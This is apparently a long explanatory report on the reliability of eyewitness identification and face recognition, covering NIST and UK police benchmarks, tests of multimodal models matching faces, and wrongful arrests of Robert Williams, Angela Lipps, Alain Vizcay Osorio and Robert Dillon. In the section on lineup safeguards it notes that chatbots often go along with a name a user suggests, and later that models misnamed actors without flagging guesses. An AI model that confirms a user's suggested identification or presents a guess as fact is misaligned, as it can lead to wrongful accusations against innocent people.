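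Police also don't always have much reason to suspect the person they put in a lineup. Wixted and Wells cite a study of 306 lineups in Northern California in which a witness had chosen someone. Investigators had no evidence against the suspect beforehand in 40% of them, and very little in another 30%. In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence against a suspect before holding a lineup.

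In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022) object to treating a witness's initial confidence as more important than everything else about a case. They also argue that supporters of this approach have overstated what is known about witnesses' initial confidence in the cases that DNA overturned. Another group of researchers replied to the 2017 review from the opposite side, presenting evidence that confidence is informative even when a lineup is flawed. Both points can be right, because a confident witness shown a biased lineup may be more reliable than a hesitant one and still be wrong a third of the time.

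Doubt at the first identification is therefore a more dependable signal than confidence. Wixted and Wells found that doubt warns of a possible mistake whether or not the lineup was well run, and that warning would have applied to the five minutes Thompson spent with the photographs. Jurors who hear a very confident witness need to know how the police ran the lineup before they can judge how much weight to give that confidence.

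### Why 70% is not an error rate

Mistaken identification played a part in about 70% of the American convictions that DNA testing has overturned. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* gives that share for 364 people, and Garrett found 76% among the first 250. Kothari (2026), in *Five Facts About DNA Testing and Wrongful Convictions in 2026*, reports more than 600 exonerations to which DNA has contributed. That appears to be a broader count, so the share could differ.

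These figures describe exonerations, so they don't mean that witnesses are wrong 70% of the time. Suppose 1,000 witnesses each identify a suspect and 970 are right. If DNA later cleared some of the other 30, mistaken identification would have played a part in all of those exonerations, even though only 3% of the witnesses were wrong.

The share also depends on the type of crime. DNA exonerations include many rape cases, in which the victim usually survives and has seen the attacker. Among 130 people exonerated of murder, the Innocence Project found mistaken identification in 40 cases, or 31%. According to The Marshall Project, witnesses pick a filler in 20 to 25% of police lineups. These are the most visible mistakes, but they hardly appear in exoneration figures, since nobody goes to prison as a result.

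### Comparing strangers with both pictures in view

People often misidentify faces even when they don't have to rely on memory. In *Verification of Face Identities From Images Captured on Video*, Vicki Bruce and colleagues (1999) showed volunteers a good-quality video still of a young man next to ten photographs of similar-looking young men, and asked whether he was among them and, if so, which he was. Although the pictures were all taken on the same day, the volunteers were right only about 70% of the time, both when he was among the ten and when he was not.

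Doing this for a living does not necessarily help. David White and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had Australian passport officers compare people standing in front of them with photographs. When the photograph showed someone else, the officers accepted it 14% of the time. They did no better than students, and officers with long experience did no better than new ones, though a few individuals were very accurate. (Trained forensic examiners, who compare faces slowly and by a set method, are a different group.)

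People who know the face find such tasks easy. Rob Jenkins and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in Photos of the Same Face*, asked volunteers to sort 40 photographs into one pile per person. The photographs showed only two people, both Dutch celebrities. British volunteers who did not know them made seven or eight piles on average, while Dutch volunteers who knew them almost always made two.

People who have seen a friend tired, laughing, sunburnt and ten years younger have learned how much her face can change. When they have only one picture of a stranger, it's hard to tell which parts of it belong to the face and which to the lighting, the camera or the haircut. Knowing how a friend's face varies doesn't help them recognize a stranger's.

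This limits how well a user can check an assistant's answer. If an assistant says that the man in the grey coat is Paul Harker, the user might look up a photograph of Harker and compare the two, but Bruce's volunteers got that task wrong about three times in ten. A colleague of Harker's who recognizes him in the still offers much better evidence. Likewise, a Be My Eyes volunteer who compares two pictures of a blind user's brother is doing roughly the same task as the passport officers, and a cousin would do it better.

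### Lineup safeguards in a conversation with an assistant

In *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, Wells and colleagues (2020) make nine recommendations for police. They recommend that police have evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup, and that they avoid showing a witness the same suspect twice. They also call for fair fillers, an officer who does not know which person is the suspect, a warning that the culprit may be absent, and an immediate statement of confidence from the witness.

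Thompson's photo session clearly met only the standard for the warning. All six men in the photographs were suspects, so the police could have charged anyone she chose. The detective knew who they were, and nobody properly recorded her confidence before the officers praised her choice.

The requirement for prior evidence applies most directly to an assistant. If a user uploads the still from the shop and asks, "Is this Paul Harker?", the assistant can ask why the user thinks so. "He works there and was on shift" is a reason that does not depend on the face, unlike "He looks like him."

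That question also resembles what police call a showup, in which a witness sees one person and says yes or no. Garrett describes the case of McKinley Cromedy. A rape victim looked through thousands of police photographs, including his, and did not choose him. Almost eight months later she saw him in the street and thought he was her attacker. Police picked him up and showed her only him, through one-way glass, and she identified him. His lawyer compared the procedure to a true-or-false question. DNA tests later cleared Cromedy.

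A user who supplies the name puts the assistant in that witness's position. Chatbots often go along with what a user suggests, and the question gives them no other candidate. The assistant is also in the officer's position, because "yes, that looks like him" is the kind of remark that turned Thompson's guess into certainty. The user and the assistant may then each treat the other's agreement as evidence, although both judgments began with one impression of a likeness.

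Withholding the suspected name from the assistant is easy in principle, since the user can leave it out or the software can remove it before comparing the pictures. Fillers are harder to provide, because few users would go to the trouble of uploading the still with photographs of Harker and five other bearded men of about his age, so that choosing one of the others would reveal a mistake. Developers can instead test before release whether an assistant picks a lookalike when the right person is missing. They can also build in the warning by making "none of these" and "I don't know" acceptable answers.

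The last safeguard is partly automatic, since a chat records what the assistant first wrote and how sure it sounded. But the evidence that first confidence predicts accuracy comes from adult human witnesses, and it may not apply to an assistant's "almost certainly." Asking again later in the same chat does not provide a second opinion, because the name is already in the conversation, much as Cotton's photograph was already in Thompson's mind when she saw him in the live lineup.

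## Tests of how well machines recognise faces

Researchers can test face recognition software more thoroughly than they can test witnesses, because they can run the same program on millions of photographs of people whose identities they already know. Dedicated systems now make very few mistakes on clear photographs. The multimodal models that researchers have tested are much worse at comparing faces.

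### How NIST tests face search

Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes two error rates for searches with a threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that don't return the right person above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people known to be absent from the gallery that return anyone.

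The false positive rate is measured per search, whereas Apple's figure of 1 in 1 million for its phones is per comparison. Each search involves more comparisons as the gallery grows, so a system's false positive rate rises even if its software stays the same.

NIST also tests software with no threshold, which is how most detectives use it. Every search then returns somebody, so the published score covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* gives an example from March 2025, in which software from Keyless searched a gallery of 1.6 million good mugshots using poor webcam pictures. It ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches, yet came eleventh among the programs tested. That figure would not apply to a search for Paul Harker if he has never been arrested, because he would not be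 in a gallery of mugshots.

### Clear portraits, turned heads and distant cameras

Error rates on clear portraits have been low for years. NIST (2019) reported that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches of a gallery of 12 million. It attributed most of these errors to ageing, facial injury and poor images. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

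Software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found when tested with a threshold in place, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps in accuracy between developers were narrowing by August 2026.

Some of the remaining errors may not be caused by the software. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk by an employee of the face recognition company ROC, showed that accuracy on mugshots in one-to-one tests had barely changed in three years. Klare asked what it means when all ten of the best algorithms get the same comparison wrong. The cause could be twins or a bad picture, but it could also be a photograph filed under the wrong name.

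NIST (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Software has also improved quickly on harder pictures. According to Klare, several algorithms can now match a front-view mugshot to a side-view one, ranking the right person first about 95% of the time in a gallery of 1.6 million.

Accuracy on video depends heavily on the setting. On footage from a transport concourse, Hom and colleagues report that the best miss rate fell from 35% in 2015 to 5% in 2024, with 48,000 people in the gallery. On television footage of celebrities, it fell from 62% to 20%, with only 935 people in the gallery. The celebrities often had their heads turned, and the gallery pictures were also uncontrolled. NIST allowed a different number of false positives in each test, so the results are only roughly comparable. With a long lens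 and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but accuracy dropped significantly from 650 metres.

The best software in the world missed one in five celebrities in the footage, which is probably closer than a mugshot to what people upload to an assistant.

### The British police tests

In 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences in 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Software has changed a great deal since then, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that such differences were still present in NIST's September 2026 results.

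The most detailed recent figures come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory tested the software that searches the Police National Database, a store of police records that includes custody photographs. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. When the collection included a picture of the volunteer and no minimum similarity score was set for a match, the software ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

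The threshold made a large difference to searches for people who were not in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

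At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%, so race alone does not explain the result for Black women. There were also more false positives for younger people than for people over 42.

The person harmed by a false positive is usually somebody in the gallery, who may become a suspect. That person is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly ranked first if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, would be 9% of the people wrongly ranked first. White men make up about 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those wrongly ranked first. The laboratory also noted that whom police search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

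A strict threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive, and searches still found nine people in ten. Police leaders ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

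That fall is far steeper than the test would predict. On the volunteers' photographs, going from the loosest threshold in the table to the strictest lost only about 8% of the true matches. Either most of the leads that disappeared were wrong, or true matches score much lower on real crime images than on the volunteers' clear photographs, or both. The 56% and 14% figures are not enough to tell which.

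The software was also an old version. Its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later upgrades are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

Its planned replacement, from the company Idemia, did better on the same volunteers. The Home Office evaluation found a range of thresholds at which the software identified everyone in the gallery and matched nobody who was absent from it. At a looser threshold that produced 5% false positives overall, the evaluation reported only one statistically significant difference, which was by age.

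The Cognitec software had no false positives at 0.90 in 3,914 searches, but a test of this size cannot show that its true false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 in 1,300, a test of this size would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty. The real uncertainty is greater, because the searches used several photographs of each volunteer and so were not independent.

Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, is a harder test because people are moving. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past cameras on busy London streets. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on it and raised a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 of those who were not. Recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford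 Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. That spread was slightly wider than the one between demographic groups, although every day of filming was bright and sunny.

The laboratory had run that test with 180,000 faces, then scaled the result down by assuming that false alerts shrink in proportion to the list. The same assumption can be used to scale up. The Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That is about 90 times the gallery in the Cognitec test, so the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 could rise to roughly one search in six. This is a rough guess, because the assumption is only reliable while the rates are small.

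Field results can be excellent when the watchlist is short and the match threshold is strict. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. This figure does not include people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, because nobody can count them.

### Asking a general model whether two faces match

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's yes-or-no test used photographs from six standard datasets, with 6,000 pairs in each. Half of the pairs showed the same person twice, so guessing would score 50%. The best general model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, compared with 97.3% for a dedicated system.

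| What the pairs were like | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Both faces from the front | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| One from the front, one from the side | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Very different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Thirty years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |

Several models did no better than chance. One scored 50.00% on all six datasets, which is what it would get by giving the same answer every time. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3%, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.6%.

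Even 93.3% accuracy is poor for the photo album suggested for blind users, in which an assistant would compare a face with those of fifty friends and relatives. If the model's mistakes were split evenly between false matches and misses, it would wrongly match about 6.7% of pairs of different people. Comparing one stranger with all fifty would then produce about three false matches on average.

The researchers also compared four demographic groups. Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 60.4% of pairs of African faces and 76.7% of pairs of white faces. The dedicated system made far fewer errors, scoring 98.3% and 99.3%, but its errors were about two and a half times as common for African faces as for white faces.

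The study's results may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the datasets' licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models and the models they did test are now old. An accuracy figure also combines false matches with misses, so it doesn't show which error a model makes more often. Someone looking for her brother could fail to find him because of a miss, or be given a stranger because of a false match.

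### Newer models and infrared cameras

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested newer models on comparing an ordinary photograph with an infrared or thermal image, a problem that comes up with cameras that work in low light. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the two images showed the same person, and the researchers then looked for a workable threshold.

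The best results were for near-infrared pictures, which look much like black-and-white photographs. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs showing different people, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 85.7% of near-infrared pairs showing the same person, but only 4.0% of thermal pairs. A dedicated system trained only on ordinary photographs accepted every near-infrared pair showing the same person but just 30.3% of the thermal ones. A version adapted to other cameras accepted 82.0% of the thermal ones. Dedicated software can therefore also fail badly on kinds of pictures it was not trained on.

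On a second near-infrared dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 35.1% of the true pairs at the same 1% limit. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and misses are equally common, was 2.9% on both datasets, so that measure alone would not have shown the difference.

Showing the model an example of a matching pair and a non-matching pair before the test did not reliably help. Its near-infrared result fell from 85.7% to 72.0%, while its thermal result rose from 4.0% to 13.2%.

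### Matching a face and remembering a name

Comparing two photographs is a different skill from naming the person in one. A model can match two pictures of the same woman without information about who she is, but to name her from one picture, it must have learned her name along with her face or found the name somewhere else.

A model can be good at comparing faces but poor at naming people, or the reverse. Dedicated software compares faces very well, but the only names it can supply are the labels in its gallery. In a test by Rubab and colleagues, CLIP was far better at naming celebrities who had many pictures in the dataset than those who had only one. A model with the same pattern could impress someone who tries it on film stars but be useless for identifying their neighbours.

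The yes-or-no tests do not completely separate recognising a person from comparing two faces, because many of the people in them are famous. One of Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's datasets consists of pictures of 500 celebrities. A model might answer "yes" because it recognises the same actor in both pictures, without comparing the faces closely. If so, its score would overstate how well it compares the faces of private people.

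### Whether a model knows when it does not know

A wrong name does less harm if the system presents it as uncertain. Researchers call a system calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives as 80% likely are correct.

The 0-to-100 scores in the infrared study give some evidence about calibration, although the study did not measure it directly. On the second near-infrared dataset, Google's Gemma-3-27B accepted no true pairs at any threshold that kept false matches to 1%. More than one in a hundred pairs of strangers must therefore have scored at least as high as the model's best true match. A user who asked the model for a percentage could not have told from even its highest score whether it had the right person.

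Some models failed to give a usable number for up to 11% of the pairs, and Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues left these out of the accuracy figures. This is a sensible way to measure the scores the models did give, but it doesn't count declining to answer as correct, even though that may be the right response to a hard pair.

Two models misnamed the actors on the film poster in July 2025, and only one model's answer included a warning that it was a guess.

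How often a model guesses can matter as much as how many faces it can recognise. Suppose two models each name the person correctly in 60 out of 100 photographs. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 40, the second does so on 5%, and each gives no name for the rest, the first produces 24 wrong names and the second produces two. A model can identify almost no private people from memory, so for photographs of them, how often it guesses would matter more than how many faces it can recognise.

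### What a benchmark can tell someone with a blurred photograph

Suppose a user has a blurred picture of a man on a station platform, and an assistant that uses dedicated software offers a name. The company says on its website that the software is 99.9% accurate.

The 99.9% figure is an average over the pictures in the test. In the British tests, the photographers retook any phone picture that was out of focus, and each face was large enough to leave about 200 pixels between the eyes. The user's picture would never have been in the test. The 99.9% may also cover only people who were in the gallery, and the user does not know whether the man on the platform is in it. As the earlier calculations for a gallery of 10 million showed, whether he is in the gallery can matter more than the software's error rate.

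Benchmarks are more useful for ruling a tool out than for approving it. If a model is wrong about a third of the time when two photographs were taken thirty years apart, it is a bad choice for deciding whether a girl in an old school picture is the user's grandmother. A high score on clear portraits means only that the tool is worth trying on less clear ones.

A developer could get a more relevant figure by blurring clear photographs of consenting people to match the user's picture, then running the search with and without the right person in the gallery. This would show how often the software finds the right person at that level of blur and how often it names somebody else.

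Klare argues that when a picture is so poor that all the best algorithms fail, often the most a system can do is flag and reject it. However, Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports on tests by NIST and others in which a poor quality score did not always predict a failed match. An assistant that relied on such a score would reject some pictures that the software could have matched correctly.

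## Wrongful arrests after face searches in Detroit, Fargo and Florence

Most American police agencies officially treat a face search result as an investigative lead, so officers are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. People have still been jailed based on a search, and their lawsuits show fairly precisely how it happened. Much of the detail comes from complaints, which contain one side's allegations until a court tests them.

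### Robert Williams and the store's security contractor

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The image used for the face search came from the store's security video, which gave police two blurry photographs, Metro Times reports. The search flagged the driver's license photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in the suburb of Farmington Hills, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

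A detective put that photograph in a lineup and showed it to a contractor who handled security for the store. She picked Williams, though she had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video as the police. The detective then obtained an arrest warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, calls both the search and the lineup unreliable in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*. His suit alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application. Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time.

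Police arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. When officers showed him the pictures from the store, he told them, "No, this is not me" (Jones, 2026). Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later but kept the right to refile it. Williams eventually worked out that he had been driving home from work during the theft, and he found a video he had posted from the car.

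He was lucky to have an alibi. The theft had happened more than a year before his arrest, and few people can prove where they were on an ordinary evening that long ago.

### Why a lineup after a search adds so little

The detective's two pieces of evidence, a search result and a witness, both relied on the same resemblance between Williams and the man in the video. The software picked Williams's photograph because of that resemblance. The contractor, who knew the thief only from the video, then picked the photograph that looked most like the thief.

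Even when a witness saw the crime in person, a face search makes her memory much less useful as evidence in a lineup. If the search returns an innocent man, he looks like the culprit, but nobody chose the fillers in the lineup for their resemblance to the culprit. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, told Michigan Public in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that police had in effect "used a computer to create a rigged lineup".

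Gary Wells's staged-crime experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a lineup adds to a face-search lead. Suppose half of all search leads are right, and police build 100 lineups on them. In the 50 with the culprit, 54% of witnesses pick him, as in the experiment, for 27 correct picks. In the other 50, the suspect is an innocent lookalike. If 38% of witnesses pick him, as they did one innocent person in the experiment, that adds 19 wrong picks. Of the 46 suspects picked, 27 are guilty, so a pick raises the probability of guilt only from 50% to 59%.

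If police had instead found the innocent suspects through something unrelated to their faces, such as a phone number, those suspects would look no more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. Each would get an even share of the mistaken choices, about 14% of witnesses, so witnesses would pick seven of these innocent suspects. About 80% of the suspects picked would then be guilty. These percentages come from one experiment and would differ in real cases, but a witness with an equally good memory gives much weaker evidence when a face search produced the suspect.

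A witness's identification can also lead police to disregard evidence that should have ended the case. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking, although the woman who committed it was not visibly pregnant.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and, under the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), admitted no liability. It also accepted rules that a court can enforce for four years:

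- Police may not arrest anyone solely on a face search result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a search alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- The examiner who runs a search must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made it less reliable.
- Officers must have training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
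- The department must audit the cases since February 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

Most of these terms appear in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. The duty to disclose appears in the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, and the audit's starting date appears in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Acker and O'Hara's (2023) summary of the court record.

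The two rules about lineups provide most of the protection. A ban on arresting people "solely" because of a search would not have protected Williams, since the detective could also cite the contractor's identification. The ACLU of Michigan says that this kind of lineup led to every wrongful arrest from face recognition in Detroit. The agreement binds only Detroit. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls its policies the best in the country for departments that insist on using the technology, though the group would prefer that they didn't.

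### Angela Lipps and the 163 days

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Charging documents say that Fargo police used face recognition to identify the woman in surveillance videos, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. A later lawsuit alleges that the search instead used the photograph on the fake card, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

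A forger can put anybody's photograph on a card, so a match with the card would not show whether the woman at the bank counter was the woman in the photograph.

The search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. The detective looked at her social media accounts and driver's license photograph. He wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, and hairstyle and color, according to a WDAY News report that the internet user rainwall reposted. Those are all aspects of appearance, and the software had already selected Lipps because she looked like the suspect. The detective was also comparing pictures of strangers, which people do badly. Lipps told WDAY that nobody from the Fargo police called to question her.

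US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting four children. She faced eight felony charges.

News reports of her time in jail range from "more than 5 months" to six months. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before North Dakota officers picked her up on October 30, and she was released 55 days later, on Christmas Eve. The dates add up to 163 days, a little over five months. *Clear View of Police Using AI to Jail an Innocent Woman*, from flyingpenguin, gives the same figure.

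Lipps's lawyer cleared her with bank records that showed her buying things in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the times of the thefts. Gall (2026) reports that these records prompted her first interview with the police, which Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* dates to December 19. Prosecutors dropped the charges five days later. By then she had lost her home, car and dog.

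Police could have checked much of this in July. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that the police had the thief's fingerprints and DNA, and could have looked into an alibi or sought a warrant for phone location records.

In March 2026 the Fargo police admitted mistakes in the investigation but did not apologize, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). FindLaw reports that the police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in defense that the county prosecutor's office had asked for the warrant, that a judge had agreed there was probable cause, and that Lipps waited so long in Tennessee because she contested her transfer to North Dakota.

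Both points are valid but limited. A judge can weigh only what the application contains, and Lipps alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, left out that face search results are leads that need independent corroboration. The dispute over her transfer may explain much of the 108 days, but not why she then waited another seven weeks in North Dakota for an interview.

Lipps sued the city and Heck in September 2026 for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman in the footage, and that the Fargo police had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition. She also says that police in neighboring West Fargo had thought the same search result was not enough on its own to support charges.

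### The ruling in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case

According to the complaint in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, did have a policy that face recognition may only supply leads and cannot establish identity on its own.

A detective there, Ryan Kilmer, was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent check. Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the man presented the check. Osorio then sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on face recognition to identify him and failed to verify the result.

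On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also found "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

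Kilmer had asked for qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. The judge refused it at this stage.

The ruling decides less than the quotation suggests. When a defendant asks a judge to throw out a suit at the start, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet found that he relied on the search alone. He can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, and a jury could still side with him. Other federal courts may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

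The quoted principle also covers only arrests made with no corroboration, and it doesn't specify how much corroboration is enough. An officer who held a lineup after the search, as the Detroit detective did, would say that he had corroboration.

A smaller problem is that the phrase "conclusion by AI" is misleading. Face search software finds pictures that look alike, and a person concludes that they show the same man and that the man in the first picture did something illegal.

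### Robert Dillon and the count of known cases

Nearly everything that went wrong in the other three cases also went wrong in Robert Dillon's case in Florida. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a system called FACES. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, FACES uses software from Idemia and gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%.

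A sergeant described the match to Jacksonville Beach investigators as "a 93% match on facial features", and the complaint says the lead detective treated it as nearly certain, Hoodline (2026) reports. But a similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person, and it does not reflect where a person lives. Dillon, 52, lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from the restaurant.

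A restaurant employee picked Dillon from a photo lineup, and police used that and the face search result to get a warrant, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* lists three facts the warrant application left out: the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, Dillon had told police he had never been to the city, and a search of license plate readers had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 even though the independent evidence they had sought pointed away from him. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks.

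He sued in June 2026. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates FACES, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that FACES results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this "unequivocally clear". It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat a search result as probable cause, and that only an officer who did so could be liable. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

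In June 2026 the ACLU counted Dillon among at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on face recognition. A January 2025 entry listed in the AI Incident Database's *Florence Kentucky Police Department* had put the number at eight or more. Payne (2026) has since described another wrongful arrest by Jacksonville officers, of a 38-year-old father she calls Nick, in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. If the ACLU had not already counted him, the total is at least 16. Biometric Update reported that most of the people in an earlier tally of twelve were Black. That is consistent with the demographic differences that tests have found, but there are too few cases to prove the cause.

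Nobody can turn this count into an error rate, because American police publish no national figures on how many people they have arrested after face searches or how many of those people were innocent.

Innocent people arrested after face searches are especially hard to count, because police files often don't mention the search. Criminal Legal News explains that a police report may say only that officers identified a suspect after reviewing footage "and subsequent investigation". In Louisiana, a detective seeking a warrant for Randal Quran Reid wrote that a "credible source" had identified him. Fortune (2023) reports that Reid's lawyer believes the source was face recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail over handbags stolen in a state he had never visited. When a case collapses, a court may also order the record erased, which makes the mistake harder to count. A judge ordered this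 for Nick, but a police report that should have been erased survived.

Most of the known cases involve people who could prove they were somewhere else. Lipps had bank records, and Osorio could show he was not at the bank. Someone who had spent the day home alone nearby might have pleaded guilty in exchange for a short sentence, and the case would then be recorded as solved.

Face searches must produce far more wrong names than wrongful arrests. If a detective looks into a lead, finds that the man was in prison the week of the crime and drops it, the search has still produced a wrong name, but no lawsuit follows.

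### The case for the searches

Police value face searches because a picture of a stranger is otherwise very hard to use. Without one, a detective with a clear still but no name can circulate the image and wait for a call. The anonymous caller who named Ronald Cotton from a sketch also gave police a lead based on a likeness, and may well have been less accurate at matching faces than modern software.

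New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, reported in a 2019 newspaper article that his detectives had requested 7,024 face searches in 2018. The searches produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. Some of those cases were violent crimes that police might not otherwise have solved.

These figures count arrests, though, not convictions, so they don't show how many of the 998 people were guilty or how many police would have found without the searches. The arrests of Williams, Lipps, Osorio and Dillon would have counted as successes in such a table until the charges failed. Still, if one department made nearly a thousand arrests in a year, a national total of 15 or 16 known mistakes over several years suggests that most searches don't lead to a wrongful arrest. Unknown cases would have to outnumber the known ones many times over to change that conclusion, which is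 possible but unproven.

A study led by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found lower rates of serious violence, including homicide, after police adopted face recognition. The study did not count solved crimes. Departments that buy this software also often buy other things at the same time, so its effect is hard to isolate.

A face search helped police identify the gunman who killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, in June 2018. Officers found him hiding under a desk, but he would not give his name and the fingerprint system was slow. A search of the state's photographs matched him to Jarrod Ramos, who later pleaded guilty. Police already had strong evidence that the man in custody was the killer, so they needed the search only for his name. A wrong match would have delayed them and might have sent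 officers to the wrong house, but it would not have put an innocent man in jail for murder.

The live cameras in London have a similar advantage, because an officer who stops a passer-by after an alert can ask for identification before deciding on an arrest. If the watchlist match is Paul Harker and the man's driving license has a different name, the alert was probably wrong. Identification could not have helped Williams in this way, because the police already knew his name and their mistake was believing he was the man in the video.

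### What officers did with a lead

The deputies in Randal Quran Reid's case had a rule, as in the other four cases here. According to his lawsuit, an email from the deputy chief said that members of the force "were told again" that they needed additional evidence when they used face recognition for a warrant.

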